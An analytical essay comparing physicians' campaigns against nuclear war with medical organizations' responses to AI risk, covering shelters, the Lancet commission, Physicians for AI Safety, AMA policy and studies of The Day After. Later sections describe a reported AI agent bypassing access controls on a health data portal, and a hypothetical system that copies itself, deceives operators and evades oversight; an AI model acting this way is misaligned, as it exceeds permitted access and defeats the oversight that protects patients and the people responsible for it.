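*The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Office of Technology Assessment study that doctors used to argue against civil defense, also gave some support to it. One of its main findings about Detroit was that "an alert and informed population" could have greatly reduced casualties. Shelter might matter because, by Abrams's figures, radiation from fallout drops to a tenth of its initial intensity after seven hours, a hundredth after 49 hours and a thousandth after two weeks. People who could stay under cover that long would avoid the worst of it.

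Lown's group had replied in 1962 that firestorms would suck the oxygen out of shelters and suffocate the people inside. Brody made the same point, citing the wartime fires in Dresden, Hamburg and Tokyo. He added that people might have only 15 minutes to reach a shelter, and that adequate city shelters could cost more than the country spent on health care. These are good objections to shelters near the explosion, but they are weaker for towns outside the blast zone, where Brody's own requirements of food, clean water, sanitation and power for up to four weeks were demanding but not absurd.

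Brody also argued that doctors should stay out of civil defense because medical plans for nuclear war could encourage leaders to take more risks. If doctors refused to make such plans, he reasoned, leaders would have to assume that civilian losses would be unacceptable. He asked readers to imagine a government that promotes smoking, fatty food and idleness to help certain industries, then asks doctors to hand out aspirin under the slogan "You Can Survive Coronary Disease". The aspirin might save a few people, but it would also make the policy look safe.

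Brody said that this refusal rested on hard facts rather than a disagreement over policy. His facts show that the plans would save relatively few people. But a doctor would normally save those few unless the planning made war more likely, and the claim that it would is a prediction about how presidents and generals behave. That prediction is close to the logic of deterrence, since it relies on leaders being afraid for their own cities. Brody may well have been right, but if he was wrong and war came, some people would have died because doctors had declined to write a plan.

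### Calling it a medical issue

"Nuclear war is a medical issue, not a political issue," Caldicott told her San Francisco audience in 1981. This framing was very useful to cautious doctors because it let them give a talk on the subject at work without feeling that they were campaigning. A medical society has members from both parties and no procedure for deciding how many missiles the country needs, but its members can agree on how many burn patients a hospital can take. Framing researchers would call this amplification of a duty that doctors already accepted.

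The same restraint let Americans work with Soviet colleagues. When doctors from the two countries met in Geneva in December 1980 to plan IPPNW, they agreed to leave out conventional arms, nuclear power and human rights. That kept the group together, but it also meant staying publicly silent about Soviet dissidents, though Lown later raised the exile of one of them, Andrei Sakharov, in a conversation with Mikhail Gorbachev.

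The prevention ethic gave doctors a goal that almost everyone shared but very little help in choosing how to reach it. Caldicott suggested that if a patient asked about the Russians, the doctor should say, "I'm worried about your children." The answer was humane, but the patient's question was fair, because whether a freeze, a buildup or a negotiated cut would best protect those children depended heavily on how far Washington could trust Moscow. The Catholic bishops, by contrast, had to take a position on the first use of nuclear weapons because their doctrine covers when force is permissible.

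Some medical editors have since recommended specific policies for preventing nuclear war. In *Reducing the risks of nuclear war*, Abbasi, Ali and colleagues (2023) asked nuclear-armed states and their allies to adopt a policy of no first use, take their weapons off hair-trigger alert and pledge not to use them in current wars. They also called for negotiations to eliminate the weapons. They estimated that a war with 250 weapons could kill 120 million people outright. That is a strong reason to prevent such a war, but it doesn't show that a no-first-use pledge would prevent it. On that point, the editors cited a fact sheet from an arms-control group.

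## How medical bodies have responded to AI risk

Doctors argued in the 1980s that they had to prevent nuclear war because they could not treat its victims. This argument fits some AI disasters much better than others. The duty to protect life applies to any danger, but doctors can't say which injuries would be untreatable without knowing what the AI has done.

### Engineered pandemics

The argument is strongest for the case in which someone uses AI to make a pathogen. Altering a virus used to take an expensive laboratory and years of hands-on experience. A chatbot can search the literature, design experiments and explain each step, so more people might be able to try, though they would still need a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its AI, Claude, in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网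 (*《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类*, 2026).

A pandemic would be harder on hospitals than a single bomb in one respect, because it can fill them everywhere at about the same time and leave no region free to send help. But it takes weeks or months to spread, which gives doctors time to isolate patients and perhaps develop a vaccine, and AI might speed up the vaccine work. Doctors can therefore call an AI-assisted outbreak untreatable only if it spreads and kills faster than medicine can respond.

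Doctors have a stronger claim to be useful here than they had on nuclear war. Infectious disease specialists know which experiments are dangerous and how to detect an outbreak early, whereas cardiologists had no special knowledge of missiles.

The most prominent medical backing for concern about AI risk came on October 11, 2026, from a commission of the medical journal The Lancet. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the project took three years and that its 35 experts ranked 17 threats to health. They put only famine after a nuclear war and malicious use of AI in the top category, for threats that could cause human extinction before 2100. They left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because the chance of either in that time was so small. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes the warning that the two dangers, though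 unlikely, "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity".

The commission also estimated how many years of healthy life each threat would take by 2100 through illness, disability and early death. 凤凰网 reports about 10.4 billion for malicious AI, roughly the same as for obesity, and 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. These figures are too low for extinction, which would take 320 billion healthy years if eight billion people each lost 40. The estimates must therefore describe smaller disasters or allow for the low odds of large ones. They also don't support the site's headline that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity.

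By that account, the commission considered only one way for AI to end humanity, a biological weapon that somebody makes on purpose.

### Loss of control

*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, says the scenario most directly linked to extinction is people losing control of a highly capable AI system. Such a system might get around human oversight and alter the environment on a huge scale, without regard for whether people survived. The British family doctor Armitage (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, thinks that once a system is autonomous enough, people probably couldn't reverse its behavior. If he is right, the second step of the argument holds completely, because doctors could do nothing for the victims and nobody would get another chance at prevention.

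But the path from cause to injury is much less certain. The Boston doctors of 1962 could start from an assumed attack and the known effects of the weapons, without knowing how likely the attack was. A doctor who tried the same exercise for loss of control of an AI system would first have to guess what the system would do, with no established physics to rely on. She would mostly be repeating AI researchers' warnings, which may be right, and her medical training would add little to them.

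One answer to anyone who wants proof before acting on AI risk is that doctors often act before they are certain. A critic named Boudry agreed that AI systems able to evolve without human control would be a grave threat, but thought the threat was less close than its proponents said. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, under which governments facing serious or irreversible damage shouldn't put off cost-effective measures just because the science is unsettled. This is a good reply, but doctors must still decide which measures are cost-effective, and for AI part of the cost could fall on their patients.

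### A technology that also treats people

Nuclear weapons have no medical use, so doctors who opposed them gave up nothing in the clinic. But Armitage cites studies in which AI systems did better than clinicians at detecting breast cancer, melanoma and diabetic eye disease. If a safety rule delays tools like these, some patients who might have lived will die.

A ban on self-improving general AI would not affect software that only reads mammograms, so this objection is weak for specialized tools. It is stronger for general models, because the same model can write a discharge summary, suggest a treatment and explain a virology protocol, and limiting its capabilities could affect all three. Doctors already weigh benefits against risks when they assess a new drug, but a drug trial endangers only the people in it, and researchers can stop it. Doctors have much less practice at weighing better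 care for millions of patients against a small and disputed chance of catastrophe.

### The call for a moratorium in 2023

The first explicit attempt to do for AI what doctors had done for nuclear war appeared in BMJ Global Health on May 9, 2023. Two of the five authors held office in IPPNW, the international doctors' group against nuclear war: Ruth Mitchell chaired its board and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, described three ways in which AI could damage health:

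- Companies and governments could use it to manipulate and watch people.
- Armies and armed groups could use cheap autonomous weapons to kill on an industrial scale.
- Employers could replace tens or hundreds of millions of workers, and unemployment is bad for health.

They treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could learn the full range of human tasks, as a further and larger danger. They asked for a moratorium on self-improving AGI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*. The publisher, BMJ Group, made the demand sound much broader in the headline of its press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. A hospital could keep getting new diagnostic software under the narrower moratorium, but perhaps not under the broader one.

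The paper said IPPNW had won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize because its arguments were "principled, authoritative and evidence-based", and added, "We must do the same with AI". The paper's own evidence was strongest for harms that mostly fall outside frontier AI risk. A great deal of research links unemployment to illness, and the paper could cite past elections and surveillance programs. For AGI, it argued that the potential for machines to harm or subjugate people "is real and has to be considered". That claim is reasonable, but the paper had no evidence for it comparable to the 1962 estimates of how many doctors and hospital beds would survive a nuclear attack.

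### Richard Armitage and Physicians for AI Safety

In *Artificial general intelligence*, Armitage (May 2025) complained that health professionals had paid almost no attention to AGI. He cited IPPNW as a precedent and urged doctors to influence AGI governance. By September he had a more definite plan for a coalition of health professionals to research and explain AI's effects on health with the rigor that IPPNW had applied to nuclear weapons.

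Armitage conceded that the risks were "not as immediately visceral as nuclear explosions", but hoped that doctors could turn abstract dangers into concrete health effects. Nurses can easily picture his examples of misuse, in which attackers alter patients' records or interfere with bedside monitors. His example of loss of control is a system that pursues maternal health by forcing women to be sterilized. It shows how a machine could cause terrible harm while pursuing a good goal, but it remains a thought experiment, and doctors can't estimate its casualties.

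In September 2026 Armitage and two others launched Physicians for AI Safety. *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026), a post on an Iowa political blog, reproduces a letter in which Armitage asks for a signature. The group's one-sentence statement calls the prevention of severe harm from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The wording closely follows the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many AI scientists signed in 2023. The main change is that "severe harm" replaces "the risk of extinction". A doctor who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still sign the new version if she thinks AI could help someone kill many people.

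Armitage explains that the sentence is short so that doctors can sign it without endorsing any forecast or policy. He wants to show how many physicians see advanced AI as a threat to health and to make it easier for others to say so. He adds that the statement isn't against all AI and that many members of the group use AI in their work "to great benefit". The American College of Physicians made a similar choice in 1982 when it called for the prevention of nuclear war without naming a weapon or treaty. In both cases, leaving out what governments should do made it easier for doctors to agree.

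The letter's signatories include Ira Helfand of IPPNW, a direct link to the nuclear campaign. Helfand also helped write the 2023 editorial on nuclear war by Abbasi and colleagues. Armitage doesn't give the number of signatures, but he mentions a recent event that prompted the appeal, an AI agent's reported intrusion into an Australian health data portal.

Helfand's signature doesn't commit IPPNW, whose own message on AI is narrower. In October 2026 its newsletter, *Vital Signs* (2026), ran the slogan "Don't let AI get the bomb". It quoted Mitchell, who had helped write the call for a moratorium three years earlier, as saying that because the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems "cannot be reversed, we must eliminate nuclear weapons". It isn't obvious why governments would find it easier to give up the weapons than to remove AI from them. Mitchell's argument also makes AI another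 reason to pursue a goal IPPNW already had. The Vatican did much the same when it discussed extinction under the heading of autonomous weapons.

### The American Medical Association

The large associations have paid close attention to AI, but almost entirely to AI in medical care. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which puts the doctor at the center. At its annual meeting in June 2026 its delegates adopted a set of policies that Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, sets out in detail:

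- Tools that advise doctors should show the evidence behind their advice.
- Insurers that use AI to refuse coverage should explain the clinical logic, and should have the tools audited at least once a year.
- Doctors should ideally get training before they use AI to write medical records, because the notes may contain errors.
- AI that diagnoses or prescribes with some autonomy should work at the direction of the treating physician.

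Delegates also asked for a study of proposals to license AI systems for clinical work. Utah was already testing autonomous prescribing, and AMA chief executive John Whyte wrote a newspaper article about it after the meeting.

In August 2026 the AMA published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework that lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians. Four are to preserve patients' trust, exercise clinical judgment, lead changes in medical practice and advance the profession. The other is to "steward the responsible use of technology". The framework applies stewardship to the use of digital tools in clinical practice, whereas churches used the language of stewardship for the whole of creation.

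The American College of Physicians and the AMA both spoke out on nuclear war in the early 1980s, and in 2026 they joined four other physician organizations in a statement on AI. The College's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is dated October 1, though Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, says the groups issued it the day before. Deaton's blog post mistakenly attributes the Physicians for AI Safety sentence to these six organizations as well, but they were responding to a different provocation.

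On September 29 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He also said that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told him it was now malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. The six groups replied that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They welcomed AI as a tool and asked people to "move carefully". In context, this caution is about patient care, since the passages that Littrell quotes concern patients, doctors and their relationship, and don't mention pathogens or systems that escape control.

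### Patients, judgment and authority

These policies protect both patients and doctors, and the two are hard to separate. If an insurer's software wrongly denies an operation, the patient loses treatment and the surgeon loses a decision she used to make, so an audit of the software helps both.

Doctors' and patients' interests may diverge over autonomous AI. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla argued in JAMA, the AMA's own journal, that AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care" for the cognitive parts of medicine. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that they think such systems could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. If they are right, a rule that keeps a doctor in charge could make care worse, and the AMA would be protecting its members at patients' expense.

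In reply, Whyte pointed out that some of the studies were simulations, not blinded experiments, which is a good reason to ask for better trials before removing the doctor. He also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. That may be true, but patients can still be harmed when a doctor overrules a correct diagnosis.

The AMA says fairly openly that its AI policies are meant to protect doctors as well as patients. *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* says that the AMA's policies since 2018 have addressed risks to patients and "liability concerns for physicians". Under its standing policy, AI should improve patients' health and support doctors' professional satisfaction. The June delegates asked how licensed AI might affect "the profession". They wanted compulsory audits for insurers, but only "highly recommended" training for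 doctors who let AI write their notes. Individual doctors have been blunter about their own interests. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) quoted the physician Marc Siegel, who asked what would stop insurers from "replacing me with a cheaper, more predictable AI robot".

Still, the August framework says that it doesn't aim to preserve every task doctors now perform. A profession's self-interest can also be useful. Doctors who insist on being able to overrule a machine share that goal with people worried about losing control of AI. The AMA's version, however, covers only clinical care. It would let a doctor reject a chatbot's prescription but would do nothing about a model that helps someone build a virus or copies itself out of a company's computers.

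### Catastrophic risk

No major medical association appears to have adopted a position on catastrophic AI risk by early December 2026. The Lancet's commission was a group of experts reporting through a journal, and it had no membership to vote on its conclusions. The *AMA Journal of Ethics* devoted a 2025 issue, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, to human extinction. The issue includes an article on why "extinction medicine" should be a specialty, but articles in the journal are not AMA policy.

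Some people in medical ethics would rather the associations kept their focus on AI's present harms. A post on a BMJ medical ethics blog argued that AI already causes discrimination and labor exploitation, and that the remedy is "not to direct our gaze to the distant future" but to work with the communities that AI is harming now. This is a fair criticism of a doctor who worries about superintelligence and ignores biased software in her own hospital. It is a weaker objection to concern about engineered pandemics, which might happen soon and would probably hit poor communities hardest.

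An association could take a position on that danger without settling the dispute about loss of control. For example, the AMA could ask AI companies to let independent biosecurity experts test whether new models help people make dangerous pathogens. Its members could support that for ordinary public health reasons, and they wouldn't lose any diagnostic tools. A position on self-improving AI would be much harder to pass in a house of delegates, because members would have to rely on forecasts from outside medicine and might have to accept slower progress in tools they use every day.

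## Hiroshima, imagined attacks and the difficulty of picturing AI harm

A doctor who warned about nuclear war in 1981 was also relying on a forecast, but she could support it with measurements, photographs and witness accounts from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Campaigners used this evidence to describe what a much larger bomb would do where their listeners lived.

### What the two cities supplied

The bomb that exploded over Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, had the energy of about 12,500 tons of TNT. According to IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons Facts*, it killed more than 100,000 people and injured about 75,000 in a city of nearly 250,000. Of the city's 298 physicians, 270 were killed or injured. That left about one in ten unhurt, the same proportion PSR's founders assumed for Boston in 1962.

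Counts of the dead vary, partly because people went on dying for years. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* gives about 120,000 killed outright in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and about 210,000 dead by 1981. Japanese doctors had studied the survivors' injuries, and IPPNW's founders based their own research on that data, which let them describe the injuries that occurred at particular distances from the explosion. According to the Peace and Health Blog (2008), heat from the explosion charred wood up to 3 kilometers away and burned bare skin at 3.5 kilometers (2.2 miles).

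Some survivors could also speak for themselves. Shigeko Sasamori, who was 13 when the bomb fell on Hiroshima, gave interviews for a PSR documentary written by Edmund North and hosted by the actor Burt Lancaster. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, a review of more than 50 studies, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) noted that survivors talked almost entirely about human suffering, whereas Americans who tried to imagine a nuclear war mostly pictured ruined buildings.

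People could also visit Hiroshima. Pope John Paul II spoke at its peace memorial on February 25, 1981, and said that "to remember Hiroshima is to abhor nuclear war". The American bishops quoted the speech in their 1983 letter and wrote that Americans would have to feel sorrow over the bombings before they could reject any future use of nuclear weapons.

The bishops were probably wrong on that last point. Fiske reports that the typical American thought the attacks on Japan had been necessary and proper, but would not accept another use of nuclear weapons. The photographs could evidently move people who would never have apologized for the bombing, since someone can be moved by a picture of a burned child without deciding how the war with Japan should have ended.

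### From Hiroshima to one megaton

IPPNW's doctors thought Hiroshima was too small to serve as a full precedent. IPPNW's *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* (1981), from the group's first congress in Virginia, points out that a one-megaton bomb is 80 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.)

The distance at which a blast can knock down a given kind of building grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's energy. A one-megaton bomb, with about 80 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, would therefore flatten the same building about 4.3 times as far away, over an area about 19 times as large. This rule made Hiroshima useful as evidence about a future attack, because the physics would be the same. Anyone with a map and a compass could roughly estimate the damage to Cleveland.

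The pattern of injuries from a small bomb doesn't scale up to a large one. Among Japanese survivors, 70 percent had blast injuries, 65 percent burns and 20 percent radiation injuries (many had more than one). *Nuclear bomb and public health* applies these percentages to an imagined one-megaton explosion over Detroit with 630,000 injured, and estimates 440,000 blast injuries, 409,000 burns and 157,000 radiation injuries. The last figure should be 126,000 by this method, since that is 20 percent of 630,000. The larger problem is that the first burst of radiation from a big bomb reaches only a little farther than that from a small one, while the blast and heat reach much farther. Most people close enough to receive a dangerous dose would die of something else. A bomb that explodes high above the ground also produces very little immediate fallout, so there would probably be far fewer radiation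 injuries than the paper estimates, and burns would make up a larger share.

Hiroshima was also an inadequate precedent because help could come from its undamaged surroundings, and the Japanese rebuilt it. In the early 1980s some American officials were saying that a nuclear war would be easy to survive. T. K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it" (Overpeck, 2012, *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*). A listener who thought only of modern Hiroshima might have agreed with him. The doctors needed people to remember the city as it was in August 1945 and then imagine hundreds of cities in that state at once.

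### A bomb on the audience's own city

In their 1962 study, PSR's founders imagined a nuclear attack on Boston, using data from Japan and from the firestorms that conventional bombs had started in Hamburg. According to Miller (2018) in *Chain Reactions*, they calculated in one of the study's articles that a 20-megaton bomb on the city would destroy everything within four miles, including most of the area's hospitals.

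Changing the location helped with listeners who thought they had heard it all before. Ira Helfand, the IPPNW physician who later signed the doctors' statement on AI, told Miller that audiences are like young smokers who tell their doctor they already know cigarettes are bad. When he spells out the details, he said, "I can see their pupils dilate."

Helen Caldicott (1986), in *The effects of a nuclear strike*, asked her audience to close their eyes and imagine that someone in Moscow had pressed the button by accident 20 minutes earlier and that the bomb would land in ten minutes. She asked where they would go and where their children were. She then described the bomb exploding in the room where they were sitting, followed by its effects farther and farther away.

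The government's figures in *The Effects of Nuclear War* give roughly the following sequence for a one-megaton bomb exploding 8,000 feet above a city. Ground zero is the point directly beneath the explosion.

| Distance from ground zero | Wind at the outer edge | Buildings | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 miles | 470 mph | Even reinforced concrete collapses | Nearly everyone dies |
| 0.8 to 3 miles | 290 mph | Most factories and offices collapse, and houses become debris | Nearly everyone dies |
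| 3 to 4.4 miles | 160 mph | The blast destroys ordinary homes | About half die, and most of the rest have injuries |
| 4.4 to 5.9 miles | 95 mph | Steel-framed buildings lose their walls | About one in 20 dies, and nearly half have injuries |
| 5.9 to 11.6 miles | 35 mph | Windows shatter and roofs suffer damage | Flying glass cuts people |

These are the effects of the blast alone. The flash arrives first, and on a clear day it can seriously burn exposed skin seven or eight miles away. At five miles, the blast follows about 20 seconds later. A listener in a church hall five miles from downtown would learn that she might survive the explosion with burns and broken bones. The speaker could then turn to the shortage of hospital beds.

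Fire could kill many more people in the outer rings. Theodore Postol, a former adviser to the Navy's chief officer, calculated in 1985 that "superfires" might kill everyone within six to eight miles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Superfires’ After Nuclear Attack Could Double Toll*, he estimated that one-megaton bombs on 100 American cities would kill 36 to 56 million people, compared with 15 million in standard government studies. So it was still uncertain where each ring ended, even after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of weapons tests.

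Speakers often described a bomb much larger than one megaton. The Harvard Crimson's *Experts Urge Nuclear Weapon Control* reported that about 700 doctors and students met at Harvard in 1980, where Howard Hiatt described a 20-megaton bomb exploding on Boston. It would leave a crater half a mile wide and 300 feet deep, he said. Caldicott described a bomb of the same size, but with a crater three-quarters of a mile wide and 800 feet deep. Very few warheads of the 1980s were anywhere near that powerful.

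According to the student newspaper Synapse, Caldicott told her San Francisco audience in 1981 that a one-megaton bomb equaled 20 million tons of TNT and would obliterate everything within 30 miles. The energy figure is 20 times too high, and 30 miles is far beyond the last ring in the table. The mistake, whether hers or the reporter's, was unnecessary because the correct figures were terrible enough. An expert critic could have used it to cast doubt on everything else she said.

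### Two films

Impact Productions' *Last Epidemic* (1980) put this kind of talk on film. In the 48-minute film, doctors, scientists and military experts explained why they thought civilization could not survive even a limited nuclear war. Radio listeners could hear a version in *The Medical consequences of nuclear war* (1981), Olcott's edited highlights of a two-day PSR symposium in San Francisco.

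Irwin Redlener, a pediatrician who chaired PSR's national executive committee, said the film's pictures from Hiroshima made the point "very strongly". In *Conversation with Mike Gannon and Irwin Redlener*, a University of Florida television interview, the host asked whether PSR was trying to scare people. Redlener said PSR was trying to educate them, and that a doctor might reasonably show a smoker a picture of cancerous lungs.

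The comparison is good, except that a smoker who has seen the lungs knows what to do next. Redlener's advice on nuclear war was to "look at nuclear weapons in a different way". Gannon asked whether this meant telling politicians to reduce the danger without telling them how, and Redlener agreed that it did. He then said he personally supported the freeze, which was something viewers could vote for.

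A far larger audience, about 100 million people, saw *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that ABC broadcast on November 20, 1983. According to Overpeck, the filmmakers tried to keep it apolitical. They turned down help from the Defense Department, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war, and they dropped a reference to the new American missiles in Europe. As with the freeze proposal, people could agree that nuclear war would be horrific without agreeing on who was at fault. Freeze groups organized viewing parties anyway, and supporters of deterrence accused the network of frightening the public into supporting bad policy.

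President Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month early. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, quotes his diary, where he called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed". Craig credits the film with helping to change Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union, which may be partly true. But in the same diary entry, Reagan took the film as a reason to do everything possible to maintain a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, so the film could also reinforce a viewer's existing belief in deterrence.

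A memo in the Reagan Library recommended taking much the same approach with the public. Its writer, who had seen the film, warned that "mere quibbling" about its technical quality would hurt the case for defense. The writer wanted to steer conservative commentators toward better arguments.

*The Day After* can't explain why the churches and medical societies took up nuclear war, because it appeared six months after the Catholic bishops' vote and 19 months after the American College of Physicians' paper. The talks and *The Last Epidemic* came early enough to have had some influence. But *The Day After* provides the best evidence on whether such images change people's minds, because so many psychologists studied its audience.

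### What viewers thought and did

William Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, used nationwide telephone interviews from the evening the film aired, 510 before the broadcast and 418 after it. Support for a mutual freeze and views on how likely or severe a nuclear war would be didn't change. The one clear shift favored Reagan. The share of people who declined to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic presidential candidate, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47 percent before the film to 58 percent afterward.

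Samples of this size could easily miss a change of four or five points. Newspapers and television had also been discussing the film for weeks, which may already have affected the people interviewed earlier that evening.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, avoided this difficulty by surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterward. They found substantial effects. People thought about nuclear war more, considered themselves less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive. They felt less able to prevent a war through their own political efforts, yet were more likely to say they intended to try, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which suggests that the publicity mattered as much as the images. But without a comparison group that escaped the publicity,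 it's hard to rule out other news from that tense autumn as a cause.

Smaller studies suggest that horrible pictures don't always produce strong feelings. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) describes a telephone survey of parents on the night after the broadcast. The film had not upset their children very much overall, but it upset older children more than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference, reasoning that older children respond more to ideas and younger ones to what they see. If they were right, understanding what the bomb meant was more disturbing than watching it explode.

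In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) expected the film to discourage action because it frightened people without offering a way to remove the threat. The study compared 63 students who filled in questionnaires before and after watching the film with 316 who hadn't seen it. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear war. The result is hard to interpret, and most other studies found nothing like it.

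The studies in Fiske's review suggest that *The Day After* made people think about nuclear war for a few weeks and made their picture of it bleaker, but they repeatedly found no effect on policy preferences. A 1970 study of an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found almost the same pattern, with more anxiety and no change in views on policy. Viewers of *The Day After* called a toll-free number and contacted PSR, but mostly for information, and the White House did not receive a large volume of protest.

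This has innocent explanations. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, so few people were left to persuade, and the film never mentioned the freeze. Fiske also argues that when an issue comes to mind more often, people generally feel and act more strongly in the direction they already favored. Reagan's diary is a fairly good example of this effect.

### Numbness and inattention

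The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had a darker explanation for inaction, which he called psychic numbing. When he interviewed Hiroshima survivors in 1962, some told him that among the dead and dying they had very quickly stopped feeling anything, which protected them. Lifton came to believe that people who merely live with the threat of nuclear war go numb in a similar way. They know that the weapons could kill everyone they love, but this knowledge doesn't affect them emotionally.

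Caldicott used the idea in her 1981 talk, saying that Americans were so frightened of the bomb that they directed their fear at the Russians instead. If she and Lifton were right, a speaker who keeps describing burned bodies may at some point numb the audience further. But Lifton didn't conclude that campaigners should avoid the horror. He valued the imagination that lets some people respond to a danger when others have gone numb.

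In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske (1987) thought ordinary inattention explained most of the same facts. Most people rarely do anything political beyond voting, so it isn't surprising that they did little about nuclear war. Fiske warned psychologists against assuming that this issue ought to be different from all others.

Her explanation is simpler, and numbing is difficult to test because a calm person counts as evidence for it. But Schofield and Pavelchak found that feelings about nuclear war became more passive after the film, which is similar to what Lifton described. They also found that people became more willing to act, which doesn't fit his description. Perhaps a vivid film can make people feel helpless and still move them to act.

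Antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and in concrete detail, and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. The detailed images may have been as much a result of activism as a cause, since someone who gives talks about burns every week will picture them more clearly. It seems harder for a film to instill the belief that action can work. A church or a medical society could help instill it by giving members a meeting to go to, colleagues who agreed with them and a statement to vote on.

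### How abstract is AI risk?

Nuclear campaigners had better evidence than AI campaigners have, and people who call AI risk more abstract than nuclear war are usually comparing that evidence. But the public's picture of nuclear war was also abstract in the early 1980s. When Fiske and her colleagues asked people in a telephone survey to describe it, the typical answers had about twice as much abstract content as concrete content. One person said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Many people today could say something equally vague about AI, but abstraction alone doesn't seem to prevent a movement, since one formed against nuclear weapons.

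Loss of control has no agreed sequence of events like the flash, blast and fires of a nuclear explosion. A speaker can invent one, in which a system copies itself to other computers, earns money, deceives its operators and eventually disables a power grid. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen in exactly that way. Because imagining an event can make it seem more probable, added detail may make the audience more confident in the story when they should be less confident. The doctors could describe burns in detail without this problem because the details came from patients.

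Engineered pandemics are easier to picture. Almost everyone over the age of ten remembers Covid, so an audience can imagine the same closed schools and crowded wards with a deadlier virus. But a photograph of a full hospital wouldn't show whether a chatbot helped someone design the virus, whereas photographs of Hiroshima clearly show what the bomb did. A congregation that imagined such a pandemic might reasonably want better vaccines and have no opinion about AI companies.

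Abstract messages are at a disadvantage, but Ketelaars's figures suggest that a clear central demand may matter more. On average, 13 percent of protesters gave an organizer's point as a reason for attending when it concerned daily life, compared with 7 percent for other points. When a point appeared in the protest's main title or slogan, 49 percent mentioned it, compared with 13 percent for secondary points. These protesters had already decided to march, so the figures are weak evidence about how to persuade skeptics. They do suggest that the freeze campaign benefited from its one-word demand, and that AI campaigners could gain more from agreeing on a demand than from finding a more frightening scenario.

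### Can a small incident stand for a catastrophe?

In his letter to doctors in autumn 2026, which Deaton reproduces, Richard Armitage used a real event rather than an imagined one. By his account, the Australian prime minister disclosed on September 24 that an AI agent from OpenAI had bypassed access controls on a government health data portal. The agent had taken files that weren't public and written others to the server, and OpenAI noticed only weeks later. Armitage concluded that health infrastructure was "now within reach of AI systems that their developers cannot reliably control".

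This story is well suited to reaching doctors, because they use systems like that portal every day and their patients' records are in them. It also names a company. In Ketelaars's study, 35 percent of protesters repeated the organizers' blame when it fell on a specific person or organization, compared with 13 percent when it fell on an abstract cause. Armitage could also take PSR's second step by asking an audience in Ohio to imagine the same thing happening at their own hospital.

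But the case can't support a conclusion about catastrophe in the way Hiroshima could. No equivalent of the cube-root rule connects stolen files to the deaths of millions. If an agent can get past the controls on one portal, that is evidence that controls can fail and that a developer may be slow to notice. It doesn't show what a much more capable system would do or how many people it would hurt. Armitage's account also includes no patient whose injuries a doctor could describe.

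A small incident can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who hears about the portal may decide that the answer is better security for health data, which is worth having but would do little against a system that could defeat any security its developers devised. People who hear of many such incidents in which nobody is hurt could easily start to treat them as routine.

The closer nuclear parallel is a false alarm. In November 1979 a training program on an American warning computer made it look as though Soviet missiles were coming, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused another alarm. Nobody died either time. Campaigners could use these incidents to argue that a war might start by accident, as Caldicott did when she asked her audience to imagine a button pressed by mistake. They didn't also have to show what real missiles would do, because listeners had already seen the photographs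 from Hiroshima.

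## A danger shared by everyone and a remedy in dispute

In 1979 and 1980, false alarms made American officers fear a missile attack that would have killed Republicans and Democrats alike. The shared danger mattered to churches and medical societies because their members disagree about most political questions. A bishop who backs a labor strike sides with some parishioners against others, and a medical society that asks for a higher tobacco tax angers tobacco growers. But nobody in the parish or the society stood to gain from a nuclear war, so a speaker could warn members about it without taking sides among them.

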